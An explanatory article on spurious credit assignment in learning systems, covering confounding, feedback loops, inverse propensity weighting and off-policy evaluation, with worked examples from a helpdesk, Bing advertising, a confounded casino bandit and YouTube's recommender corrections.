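# Spurious credit assignment in systems that learn from their own deployment

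## How a system comes to credit the wrong action

Spurious credit assignment is an error in systems that learn from their own use. A video site recommends films and learns from what people then watch. A hospital program flags at-risk patients, and engineers later retrain it on what happened to those patients. A software agent finishes a task and stores a note on what seemed to work. Each takes an action, receives a result, and adjusts its estimate of how good the action is. The estimate goes wrong when the good result would have happened without the action, or when the record of results is skewed.

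This problem is much older than computers. A physician who judges a drug by the patients who happened to get it can credit the drug with results it didn't cause. Learning systems add a feedback loop, because their estimates determine which actions they take next, and those actions determine which results enter their records.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. Policies are often partly random. For example, a news site might show a sports story to 70% of its young readers and a politics story to the other 30%. The outcome, also called the reward, is the result that the operator counts, such as a click or a solved problem. Logged data is the record of the situations the system met, the actions it took and the outcomes that followed. The propensity of a logged action is the probability with which the policy chose it in that situation, so showing a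 young reader the politics story has a propensity of 0.3. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning researchers call this number the logging probability, while statisticians call it the treatment propensity.

Potential outcomes are harder to picture because most of them never happen. For each customer, every available action has a potential outcome, which is the result that would follow if the system took that action. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) writes the outcome under action $a$ as $Y(a)$. A log holds only one potential outcome per case, the one for the action the system took. If a reader clicks on a sports story, the log doesn't show whether the same reader would have clicked on the politics story. This makes the problem harder than image recognition, where the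 label "cat" is enough to tell whether any guess is right.

An action's true value is its average potential outcome over everyone the system serves. Spurious credit is a rise in the action's *estimated* value that comes from outcomes the action did not cause.

Spurious credit has four sources, and the best known is confounding. A confounder influences both which action the system takes and the outcome. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that passes each user's question to one of several language models. If the router sends the harder questions to the larger model, the larger model will look worse in the log than it is, and the smaller one will look better.

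Selective observation means that outcomes are recorded only for some cases, and which cases are recorded depends on the action or on the outcome itself. Suppose two helpdesk replies each solve 60% of problems, but the helpdesk learns the result only when a customer answers a survey. Reply A ends with a friendly invitation that draws answers from half of the satisfied customers and a fifth of the dissatisfied ones, so its recorded success rate is 79%. Reply B draws answers from the same share of both groups, so its recorded rate stays at 60%. Delayed outcomes can cause a similar error. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a Microsoft service for systems that learn from their own deployment, and warn that clickbait gets clicks quickly, so a system that learns before slower results arrive will overrate it for a while.

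A system also influences its own later data, creating a feedback loop. The loop can enlarge an error, even if it didn't cause the error, and keep the system from getting evidence against it. The remedy is exploration, which means taking some actions at random, or against the current best guess, in order to learn. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the older recommendation systems at the sites they worked with did not explore, so they could not evaluate the articles they passed over.

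Chance is the last source of wrong credit. A reply that works 60% of the time will succeed with eight or more of its first ten customers about one time in six. A system that acts on such early scores may drop an alternative that was merely unlucky before testing it enough to judge it.

Two other failures look like spurious credit from outside but need different repairs. In the first, the operator measures the wrong outcome. A helpdesk that counts closed tickets will come to favour a reply that makes people give up. That reply really did close the tickets, so the credit is correct and the fault lies in what the operator chose to count. A complete table of potential outcomes, measured in closed tickets, would eliminate spurious credit but still rank the bad reply first. In the second, the world changes. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift the interests of readers of MSN, Microsoft's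 news site, all at once. An estimate made the week before may have been right at the time.

### A helpdesk with two replies

An invented example shows the mechanism in full. A helpdesk system serves 1,000 customers with easy problems and 1,000 with hard ones, and answers each with reply A or reply B. Reply A solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. Reply B solves 95% and 40%, so it is better for everybody. The system's present policy, for whatever historical reason, gives A to a random 80% of easy customers and a random 20% of hard ones, and B to the rest. The log then looks like this (with every group performing exactly at its true rate, to keep luck out of it):

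| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| Reply B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |

A system that compares the last column concludes that A beats B by 27 points. Difficulty is the confounder, because it affects both which reply a customer gets and whether the problem goes away. Easy cases make up 0.8 of A's customers, so A's raw average is $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78$. The system should instead estimate how A would do if every customer got it. Easy cases make up 0.5 of all customers, so that average is $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 30 = 60$. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version. The observed average and the effect of acting are calculated from the same success rates,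 but the first weights the hidden conditions by how common they are among cases that got the action, and the second by how common they are overall.

More data of the same kind would shrink the margin of error but not correct the raw rates. With two million customers instead of two thousand, they would still be 78% and 51%.

Inverse propensity weighting does help. Each logged outcome counts 1/propensity times, so that rarely chosen actions get fair representation. For a policy $\pi$ that picks one action per situation, the basic formula, as Agarwal and colleagues write it, is

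$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}\,\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the situation in case $i$, $a_i$ the logged action, $r_i$ the outcome and $p_i$ the propensity. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the policy under study would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. The reason it works is short. A customer who had a probability $p$ of getting reply A turns up among A's cases with probability $p$ and then counts $1/p$ times, which makes one on average. Every customer, easy or hard, ends up with the same weight.

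For "always A", each of the 720 easy successes counts 1/0.8 times and each of the 60 hard ones counts 1/0.2 times, giving $(900 + 300)/2{,}000 = 60\%$. For "always B", the same calculation gives $(190/0.2 + 320/0.8)/2{,}000 = (950 + 400)/2{,}000 = 67.5\%$. Both figures match the true success rates exactly, and B's is higher.

The same log can be used to estimate how well a policy other than the one that produced it would do, even if nobody has run that policy. This is called off-policy evaluation. For example, someone who looked at the raw numbers might propose giving A to easy customers and B to hard ones. The formula gives an estimate of $(900 + 400)/2{,}000 = 65\%$ for that policy, which is better than the present mixture (64.5%) but worse than giving everyone B.

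Now suppose the operator retrains the system on the raw rates. A looks much better, so the new policy gives A to 95% of easy customers and 60% of hard ones. A now solves 1,035 of its 1,550 cases, about 67%, and B solves about 46% of its 450. A's lead has shrunk from 27 points to 21, but A is still ahead, so the next round of retraining will shift more cases to it. The helpdesk now solves 62% of problems, down from 64.5%. Both replies' success rates have also fallen, although neither the replies nor the customers changed, and an operator could easily mistake the drop for a change in the world.

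Inverse propensity weighting on the new log still gives 60% and 67.5%, but B's estimate is now more sensitive to individual outcomes, because only 50 easy customers get B and each success among them counts 20 times. One solved problem more or fewer among them moves B's estimate by one percentage point, compared with a quarter of a point in the old log. Engineers often cap such weights or combine them with a model that predicts outcomes ("doubly robust" estimation). If the policy gave A to everyone, B's propensity would be zero and the log would contain no B cases to reweight.

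### What the log must contain

Agarwal and colleagues store four things for every decision: the situation, the action, the outcome and the probability with which the policy chose the action. The probability is easy to neglect because the system doesn't use it after acting. In the helpdesk example, the correction for "always A" requires only the replies, their results and these probabilities. An analyst who has the right probabilities doesn't need to know which customers were the hard ones. If the probabilities are missing, the analyst has to reconstruct them from the difficulty of each case, which works only if the log recorded the same measure of difficulty that the system used when it chose.

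The stored probability also has to be correct. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, a 2025 paper on more robust weighting, allows for stored probabilities that are noisy copies of the true propensities. If the helpdesk's file gave 60% and 40% for easy customers where the truth was 80% and 20%, the formula would return 75% for A and 44% for B, again wrongly ranking A above B.

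Errors of this sort have ordinary causes. At MSN, editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm's choice. Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only the editors' story. If the log pairs that story with the probability of the algorithm's choice, the weight calculated from that probability belongs to a story the reader never saw.

Estimating a new policy's value from logged data requires some randomness in the logged choices. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias when methods that depend on a random logging policy are applied to data from one that always makes the same choice. The randomness need not be uniform, but the logging policy must take the actions that the new policy would take, and take them often enough. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson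 and Provost (2026) simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible items and estimated the value of a policy that picks among the ten best. A thousand observations from a logging policy that spread its choices over ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations from one that chose uniformly among all 10,000.

Douglas and colleagues also state two assumptions behind the formula. Consistency requires that a person's outcome depend only on the action that person received. It can fail on a social network, where what one user gets affects others. Unconfoundedness requires that, given the logged situation, the choice of action be independent of the potential outcomes. This holds by construction when software draws the reply at random with probabilities set from the logged situation, but not when a human employee picks the reply after hearing how angry the caller sounds and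 the log doesn't record the anger.

### A reversal in Bing's advertising logs

The pattern in the helpdesk table is called Simpson's paradox. A classic medical example comes from 1986 data on kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells this case before presenting its own, from the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing.

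That system estimates, for each advertisement and each position on the page, how likely a user is to click. Its designers wondered whether the estimate for the second advertisement above the search results should take account of how attractive the top one was. So they took pages that Bing had served during three consecutive hours, kept those with at least two advertisements above the results, and drew two random groups of 2,000. In one group the system's click estimate for the top advertisement was below 15%, and in the other it was 15% or more. Then they counted clicks on the *second* advertisement:

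| Click estimate for the top advertisement | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second advertisement | Pages with a high estimate for the second advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% (124/2,000) | 5.1% (92/1,823) | 18.1% (32/176) |
| High | 7.5% (149/2,000) | 4.8% (71/1,500) | 15.6% (78/500) |

(The figures are as published. A few percentages are a tenth of a point off the counts, and one page is missing from the upper row.)

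Over all pages, a strong top advertisement goes with more clicks on the one below it, so a system that learned from this column would credit the top advertisement with increasing those clicks. In each of the other two columns, a strong top advertisement goes with fewer clicks on the second. Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the user's intention. People who want to buy something type commercial queries, which bring up advertisements with high click estimates, and they also click more on everything. The estimate for the second advertisement depends on the query too, so splitting the pages by that estimate removes much of the influence of intention. The remaining relation suggests that a strong top advertisement draws clicks away from the second.

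By a rough calculation from the counts, the gap in the middle column is about 0.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.75, and the gap in the right-hand column is about 2.6 points with a standard error of about 3.3, so either could be due to chance. Even the gap over all pages, 1.25 points, is only about one and a half standard errors. The table is a good illustration of how a raw comparison can mislead, but weak evidence that top advertisements do any harm. Bottou and colleagues are cautious for a different reason, which is that unknown confounders might reverse the picture again. They add that a more accurate click model could even lose money, because it would lower the estimates for second-place advertisements on commercial pages and push some of them into the less visible sidebar. The table does not show what the net effect on revenue would be.

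To get around this, the team deliberately added randomness to the system. An advertisement has to reach a minimum score, the reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, on part of Bing's traffic, the team multiplied these reserves by a random number, which for 95% of pages lay between 0.52 and 1.74. They logged 22 million pages and reweighted them, as in the helpdesk example, to estimate what other reserve levels would have done. As a check, they ran a separate slice of traffic with reserves about 18% lower, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. Users in the randomised traffic saw slightly more advertisements above the results, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly from those of the unrandomised system. The estimates leave out how users and advertisers would react to a lasting change, because the method treats each page as a separate trial.

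### When the hidden cause also decides the best action

Randomisation removes confounding because a coin has no knowledge of the customer. For the same reason it can discard something useful. In 2015 Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, built an example around a dishonest casino. ("Bandit" is the researchers' term for the problem of choosing again and again among actions with unknown payoffs, after the slot machine's nickname.)

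The casino has two slot machines. It has found out that two things together predict which machine a gambler will pick: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. Each is true half of the time, independently of the other, and the gamblers do not notice the influence of either. The casino then sets the odds of winning according to both:

| Hidden state | Gambler's natural choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
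|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Anyone who watches the floor finds that both machines pay out 15% of the time, because gamblers keep choosing whichever machine is worse in their current state. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines by coin flip finds that both pay out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. The inspector's figure correctly measures each machine's average payout rate, but on its own it can't help a gambler choose, because the averages are equal even though one machine pays at least twice as much as the other in every state.

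Bareinboim and colleagues ran the standard bandit algorithms on this problem, and none did better than guessing. These algorithms look for the action with the highest average payoff when the player *imposes* it, which in the notation of causal inference is the $a$ that maximises $E[Y \mid do(a)]$. In this problem, all the actions have the same average payoff when imposed, so more exploration can't find a better one.

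The gambler's inclination depends on the hidden state, so it provides the missing information about that state, even though the gambler is unaware of the state itself. The proposed rule therefore picks the action $a$ that pays best among people who were *about to* choose $x$, which means maximising $E[Y_a \mid X = x]$. A gambler drawn to machine 1 is either sober with no lights blinking or drunk with lights blinking. In these two states, machine 1 would pay 10% and 20%, an average of 15%, and machine 2 would pay 50% and 40%, an average of 45%. The averages are reversed for a gambler drawn to machine 2, so going against one's inclination triples the average winnings in both cases.

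With only two machines, the figures from the floor and from the inspector are enough to work out what each machine pays gamblers drawn to the other one. Half of all gamblers are drawn to each machine. Machine 2 pays 15% to those drawn to it and 30% to gamblers assigned at random, so it must pay 45% to the rest, because $0.5 \times 15 + 0.5 \times 45 = 30$. With three or more machines, the same subtraction gives only an average over everyone drawn to the other machines. For such cases, Bareinboim and colleagues propose interrupting each player just before the choice, recording the intended action, and then randomising the actual one.

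A second set of odds in the same paper resembles the helpdesk more closely. In natural play, players win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, so a system that learned from that play would give machine 1 spurious credit. A randomised trial would correct the error by showing that machine 1 is slightly worse, at 35% against 37.5%. But following the corrected advice, "always play machine 2", wins 37.5% of the time, while following the rule that takes account of the inclination wins 45%.

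In simulations of 1,000 plays, Bareinboim and colleagues measured regret, the expected winnings lost compared with a player who knew the hidden state. With the first set of odds, a standard algorithm (Thompson sampling, which picks each action in proportion to its current estimated chance of being the best) lost about 150 wins. It lost about 11 when it received the inclination as an extra input, and a version that also used data from natural play lost about 1. With the second set, the losses were about 84, 13 and 5, so in both cases most of the gain came from recording the inclination.

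Using the player's inclination to choose a machine works perfectly in the casino because the same machine is best in both of the hidden states behind each inclination. If the two states required different machines, even the best rule based on the inclination would be wrong in some states, because the inclination does not distinguish between them. At worst, the inclination carries no information, and a player can ignore it and do as well as before. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove that the best policy that may use the inclination is never worse than the best policy that may not.

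The casino is artificial, but the same arrangement is common where software takes over decisions from people. The 2026 paper describes a shop in which a program decides when to reorder stock. One version replaces the manager and looks only at the inventory. Another first asks what the manager intends to order, then confirms or overrules it. In the constructed example, the second version does better by overruling the manager every time. It can do so because the manager's intention reflects conditions that the program cannot observe and that also affect the result. A similar problem arises when a helpdesk automates its replies. If employees used to choose between replies A and B partly by a caller's tone of voice, a randomised trial will show which reply is better on average. To find out which callers should get the other reply, the helpdesk would have to keep asking employees what they would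 have sent.

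## Video recommendations trained on their own views: YouTube

A video site can log views only of videos it shows people. If it then recommends the videos with the most views, it credits each one both for its appeal and for how often the site already showed it. Suppose a site shows video A to 9,000 people, 10% of whom watch it, and video B to 1,000 people, 20% of whom watch it. A gets 900 views and B gets 200. A model that learns from views alone will recommend A more, although B is twice as appealing, and the next log will favor A even more.

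Dividing views by showings would fix this example. It works less well on a real site, which has rarely or never shown most of its videos to any given kind of user. Many recommenders also learn by predicting the next video a user watches, using records that omit the videos the user ignored.

### An early simulation of the loop

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a community of 100 users to study repeated retraining. At each step, ten new items arrive and each user chooses one item. Each user gets a fixed benefit, or utility, from each item, and knows on average 98% of it before choosing. Users pick the item with the highest product of known utility and $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place therefore needs more than six times the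 known utility of the first item to be chosen over it, so the list strongly influences users even though they already know nearly all of each item's utility.

Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one that knew every utility. Of the four, one used overall popularity, another used item attributes, a third used the choices of a user's friends, and the last used matrix factorisation, which infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. In one set of runs, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps. In the other, they retrained at every step after the tenth, for 90 steps.

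The team measured homogeneity by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. After a single training, this overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With constant retraining, it rose above that level for all four recommenders and kept growing, without a matching gain in utility. The users who gained the least utility from a recommender were generally those whose choices had converged most with those of the user they were paired with.

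Later work has weakened the claim that the loop itself causes the convergence. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) re-created the same kind of community and compared a matrix factorisation model trained on its own recommendations with the same model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items. The model trained on random items made users more alike. In a second simulation, based on real film ratings, the loop did increase homogeneity. A model that describes everyone by a few dimensions of taste may make users look alike whatever data it learns from, so homogeneity alone is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

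### How YouTube's recommender corrected its log

Google engineers faced this problem with a catalogue of millions of videos. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of YouTube's candidate generators, programs that each propose some videos for a separate ranking model to sort. This generator learns mostly from the logs of earlier recommenders, many of them outside the team's control.

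The generator condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, the state $s$, and computes from it a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for every video $a$. The reward $R$ for a recommendation reflects what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video the user doesn't click gets an immediate reward of zero. A standard method called REINFORCE then shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

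$$\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term after $R_t$ is the direction that makes the logged video more probable for that user. Each rewarded recommendation therefore makes the model more likely to repeat it, in proportion to the reward, an update called a policy gradient. These updates are weighted correctly if the logged videos were sampled from the model's current probabilities. In an older log, the videos that earlier systems showed most often receive the most updates.

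Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten videos worth 1 to 10 points and a logging policy that favours the worst, showing the 1-point video ten times as often as the 10-point one. Without a correction, training settles on probabilities proportional to reward times past exposure. The 5-point and 6-point videos get 13.6% each, while the best video gets 4.5%, the same as the worst. The average reward is 5.5 points, the same as picking uniformly at random.

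More retraining would slowly fix this in the ten-video example if the system kept sampling from its probabilities. Each round multiplies them by the rewards again, and after ten rounds the best video would have a 46% probability. But a system that always showed its top choice would get stuck on the 5-point or the 6-point video after the first round and never collect evidence about the others.

The correction multiplies each push by an importance weight, $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of showing that video to such a user and $\beta$ is the earlier systems' probability. The helpdesk example used 1/propensity, but here the numerator is $\pi$ because the new policy is also partly random. If the old systems showed a video twice as often as the new policy would, each showing counts half. In the ten-video example, the corrected model ends up choosing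 the best video every time.

An exact correction would also multiply together the ratios for all the recommendations that followed, and adjust for how often each policy brings users into a given state. The product of so many ratios varies enormously, so Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current video, which introduces a small bias but makes training much steadier.

They also had no logged propensities. Several recommenders contributed to the log, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. So the team trained a second output of the same network to predict which video the old systems would show, and used its probabilities as $\beta$. If one system always shows a certain user video A and another always shows video B, the estimate treats the pair as a single system that picks at random. This is harmless as long as the choice of system is unrelated to how the user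 would respond. The network's inputs include the page, the device and the time, which should account for some of any such relationship.

Large weights remain a danger, so the system caps them at $e^3$, about 20.

The last step deals with the fact that YouTube recommends many videos at once. A policy trained to get a single recommendation right puts nearly all its probability on one video. What matters for a page is whether a good video appears on it at all. If the system draws $K$ times, a video with probability $p$ appears with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The slope of that expression is

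$$\lambda_K = K(1-p)^{K-1}$$

and Chen and colleagues multiply each push by it. The factor is close to $K$ for a video with little probability and falls towards zero once the video is almost sure to appear, leaving room for others. With $K = 16$ and the cap of 20, the whole multiplier works out as follows:

| Old probability $\beta$ | New probability $p$ | Ratio after capping | Factor $\lambda_{16}$ | Total multiplier |
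|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 13.8 | 138 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 20 (uncapped: 50) | 7.4 | 149 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the video already has a 99.7% chance of appearing on the page, so another view of it barely changes the model. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video per page and that a video's reward doesn't depend on its neighbours, neither of which is strictly true. In a second simulation, with two good videos worth 10 and 9 points and eight others worth 1 point each, the standard correction put almost all the probability on the 10-point video. The top-K version split the probability between the two good ones, roughly 60 to 40 by Rawat's reading of the published chart.

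### The live tests

Chen and colleagues tested each part on YouTube's users, with the amount of time people spent watching as the main measure:

| Change | View time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling some recommendations instead of always taking the most probable | no significant change | not given |
| Training on data from a 5% slice of users who got sampled recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
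| Adding importance weights | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the top-K factor, $K = 16$ | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap from $e^3$ to $e^5$ (about 148) | −0.52% | not given |

Rawat points out that each improvement became the control for the next test, so the effects don't add up to a total.

The first two rows measure the harm and the benefit of exploration separately. Sampling the recommendations did no measurable harm to the users who got them. To test whether the resulting data helped, the team divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The 90% and the first 5% got a model that always chose the most probable videos, and the last 5% got a model that sampled. The team then trained one model on data from the 90% and the first 5%, and another on the same amount of data from the 90% and the last 5%. The second model's gain of 0.07% was statistically significant, although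 only about one in nineteen users in its training set had received exploratory recommendations. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain from a full launch.

As intended, the importance weights changed the recommendations, nearly tripling the share of proposals from outside the old model's favourites. It is less clear whether users benefited. Chen and colleagues take the rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but users watched more videos in the same total time, so they spent less time on each, which could also mean that they gave up sooner. The top-K factor, the most successful change in the table, increased viewing time but slightly reduced the number of videos viewed. If more videos viewed meant more enjoyment, that result would count as a small drop in enjoyment.

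In a later test, turning off the top-K factor by setting $K$ to 1 reduced view time by 0.66%, and setting it to 2 reduced view time by 0.35%. Doubling $K$ from 16 to 32 made little difference, and $K = 8$ was slightly better than 16. So the largest measured gain came from adapting the correction to a page of many videos. The test of the cap shows the risk of over-crediting rarely shown videos instead of familiar ones. With weights of up to 148, the model could overfit to a few rarely shown videos that did well by luck.

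### Weighted, capped, self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

An analyst can use the same weights to estimate how well a policy would do, but large weights can cause problems. Suppose half of all users would watch a certain video if the site recommended it, but the logging policy shows it with probability 0.001. The analyst wants to know what would happen if the site always recommended it. Each showing gets a weight of 1/0.001, so one view counts 1,000 times. In a log of 10,000 recommendations, the video should appear about ten times. Suppose it appears 13 times and seven people watch, which would not be unusual.

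In the formulas below, $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$ (zero if the log shows a different video), $r_i$ is 1 for a view and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is 10,000. A separate model, $\hat r$, predicts the outcome for either the logged video $a_i$ or the one the new policy $\pi$ would show. Here it predicts 45% for the video in question.

| Estimator | Formula | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | $\frac{1}{n}\sum w_i r_i$ | 70% |
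| Capped at 20 | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \min(w_i, 20)\, r_i$ | 1.4% |
| Self-normalised | $\sum w_i r_i \big/ \sum w_i$ | 54% |
| Doubly robust | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \left[\hat r(x_i,\pi) + w_i\,(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i))\right]$ | 56.5% |

The plain weighted estimate is right on average over many logs, but in this log a single extra view would raise it by ten percentage points. If all 13 people had watched, the estimate would have been 130%.

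Capping the weights makes the estimate steady but, in this example, far too low, because each view now counts 20 times instead of 1,000. This error makes rarely shown videos look worse than they are. A cap does less harm when the new policy resembles the old one, because few weights then reach the cap.

Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. In effect, it compares the seven views with the 13 showings that occurred instead of the ten that the probabilities predicted. The result can't exceed 100%, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. In simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, changed little in others and sometimes made the error slightly worse. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate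 Policy Learning* (2024) describes a further problem with training a system on this estimate. In the setting it studies, where the actions are continuous quantities, training can raise the score by moving probability away from the logged actions, which shrinks the denominator without making anyone better off.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction model and uses the weighted log only to correct that model's errors. Dudík, Langford and Li proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) that the estimator is accurate if either the prediction model or the model of the past policy is good. In the example the propensities are exact, so the poor prediction of 45% does not bias the estimate, and the remaining error is due to chance.

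A quick check on any such estimate is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

which equals $n$ if all weights are the same. Take 1,000 logged recommendations, 999 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 1,000. The formula gives $1{,}999^2/1{,}000{,}999$, or about 4, so the log is worth roughly four ordinary observations. Capping the large weight at 20 would raise the figure to 742. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate if the effective sample is less than 1% of the log, which would rule out the uncapped version here.

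The formula estimates how many direct observations of the new policy would give the same variance. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that this number reduces to the formula only if the spread of the outcomes is unrelated to the weights. The formula also doesn't use the outcomes, so it can't reveal the bias that a cap introduces, and its value doesn't fall when a video never appears in the log.

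All four estimators rely on the same assumptions as the helpdesk's weighting: the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one might take, there is no hidden confounder, and users don't affect one another's responses. Double robustness doesn't protect against a hidden confounder, because it can bias both the propensities and the predictions.

Many researchers skip the weights and score a new recommender by how well it predicts a held-out part of the old log. This favors recommenders that resemble the old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, traced the distortion to a very small minority of heavily exposed items. Results that held for most of the data vanished or reversed when they added those items back. Because estimated propensities are noisy, they used them to sort the data into groups instead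 of weighting every case. They tested this method on two datasets in which users had also rated randomly chosen items. Its ranking of recommenders agreed with the ranking from the random ratings 14% and 40% better than the standard method's ranking did.

### When the recommender can compute its own probabilities

YouTube had to estimate its propensities because many systems wrote to the same log. But Krauth and colleagues observe that on a site with a single recommender, past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the preferences the model has inferred from them. The model can compute the probability of each recommendation from those preferences, so the site doesn't need to have logged it. Their method weights each rating by the inverse of that probability.

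Plain weighting fails if the site never recommends the same item to a user twice, because the probability of a repeat is zero. For an item already recommended to a user, the method uses the rating from the step when that recommendation was still possible. This is valid only if the user would respond to the recommendation the same way at any step, which is a strong assumption for news or music. The method also requires that every item had some chance of being recommended to every user at some point, and that no editor or outside event influenced both the recommendations and the ratings.

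All the evidence comes from simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method had a mean squared error of 1.82 in predicting ratings, compared with 2.00 without a correction and 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In two other simulations, it beat the uncorrected model, but a model that learned from random items usually did even better.

### Corrections in newer recommenders

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), from the Russian company VK, extends YouTube's method to whole listening sessions. The team trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. Their importance weights multiply the ratios for up to ten successive tracks, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only one ratio. A like earns 1 point and a full listen earns 0.1, with later tracks in a session counting somewhat less.

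The results depended heavily on the choice of estimator. Under the old system, sessions in the test data had earned an average of 0.59. For the new recommender, the weighted estimate was 1.47, a prediction model gave 0.54 and the doubly robust estimate was 0.63, so two estimates were above the old system's average and one was below it. All three were higher for the new recommender than for two conventionally trained ones, and all three fell when the team trained it without importance weights (to 1.29, 0.53 and 0.61). A better comparison would require a test with live users, which the study did not include.

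The best cap in these experiments was 0.5, far below YouTube's 20. A cap that low lets the weights reduce credit for choices the new policy makes less often, but not increase credit for neglected tracks. Raising the cap to 10 reduced the weighted estimate to 1.16 and left the doubly robust estimate unchanged at 0.6306. Only an engineer relying on the weighted estimate would therefore have a reason to avoid the higher cap.

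Some recent commercial recommenders, including OneRec and OxygenREC, avoid old logs at this stage. They generate new recommendations during training, and a reward model, in practice the site's ranker, scores them in place of users. Matveev and colleagues object that this trains the recommender to produce recommendations that the ranker scores highly instead of ones that serve users over the long term. A ranker trained on logged views can also pass any false credit it learned to the recommender.

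### A/B tests in which both versions share their data

Because estimates from logs are so fragile, companies usually decide by A/B test, randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing the results. Randomisation removes confounding between users and versions, but each version can still improve the other's results when both keep retraining on one pool of data.

In a hypothetical example, people watch 60 minutes of video a day on a site. Version A of the recommender explores by using some of its recommendations on unfamiliar videos, which reduces its users' watch time by one minute a day each, while version B doesn't explore. If all users contribute to the data version A gathers, any version that trains on it gains three minutes of watch time per user per day, and proportionally less if fewer users contribute.

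| Arrangement | Version A | Version B | Measured advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version alone, on all users (the truth) | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| Half the users each, pooled data | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1 |
| Half the users each, separate data | 60.5 | 60 | +0.5 |
| Whole groups of similar users, pooled data, 20% of learning crossing between groups | 61.7 | 60.3 | +1.4 |

With pooled data, B benefits from A's exploration without losing the viewing time that exploration takes up. B's test result therefore includes minutes that came from A's data, and the company launches B, the worse version.

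Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. The table follows their model for the case where data helps both versions equally. The bias in A's measured advantage is then $\gamma_B - \gamma_A$, where $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are the values of the data that A and B generate. Here the bias is $0 - 3 = -3$, which turns a true advantage of 2 into a measured disadvantage of 1.

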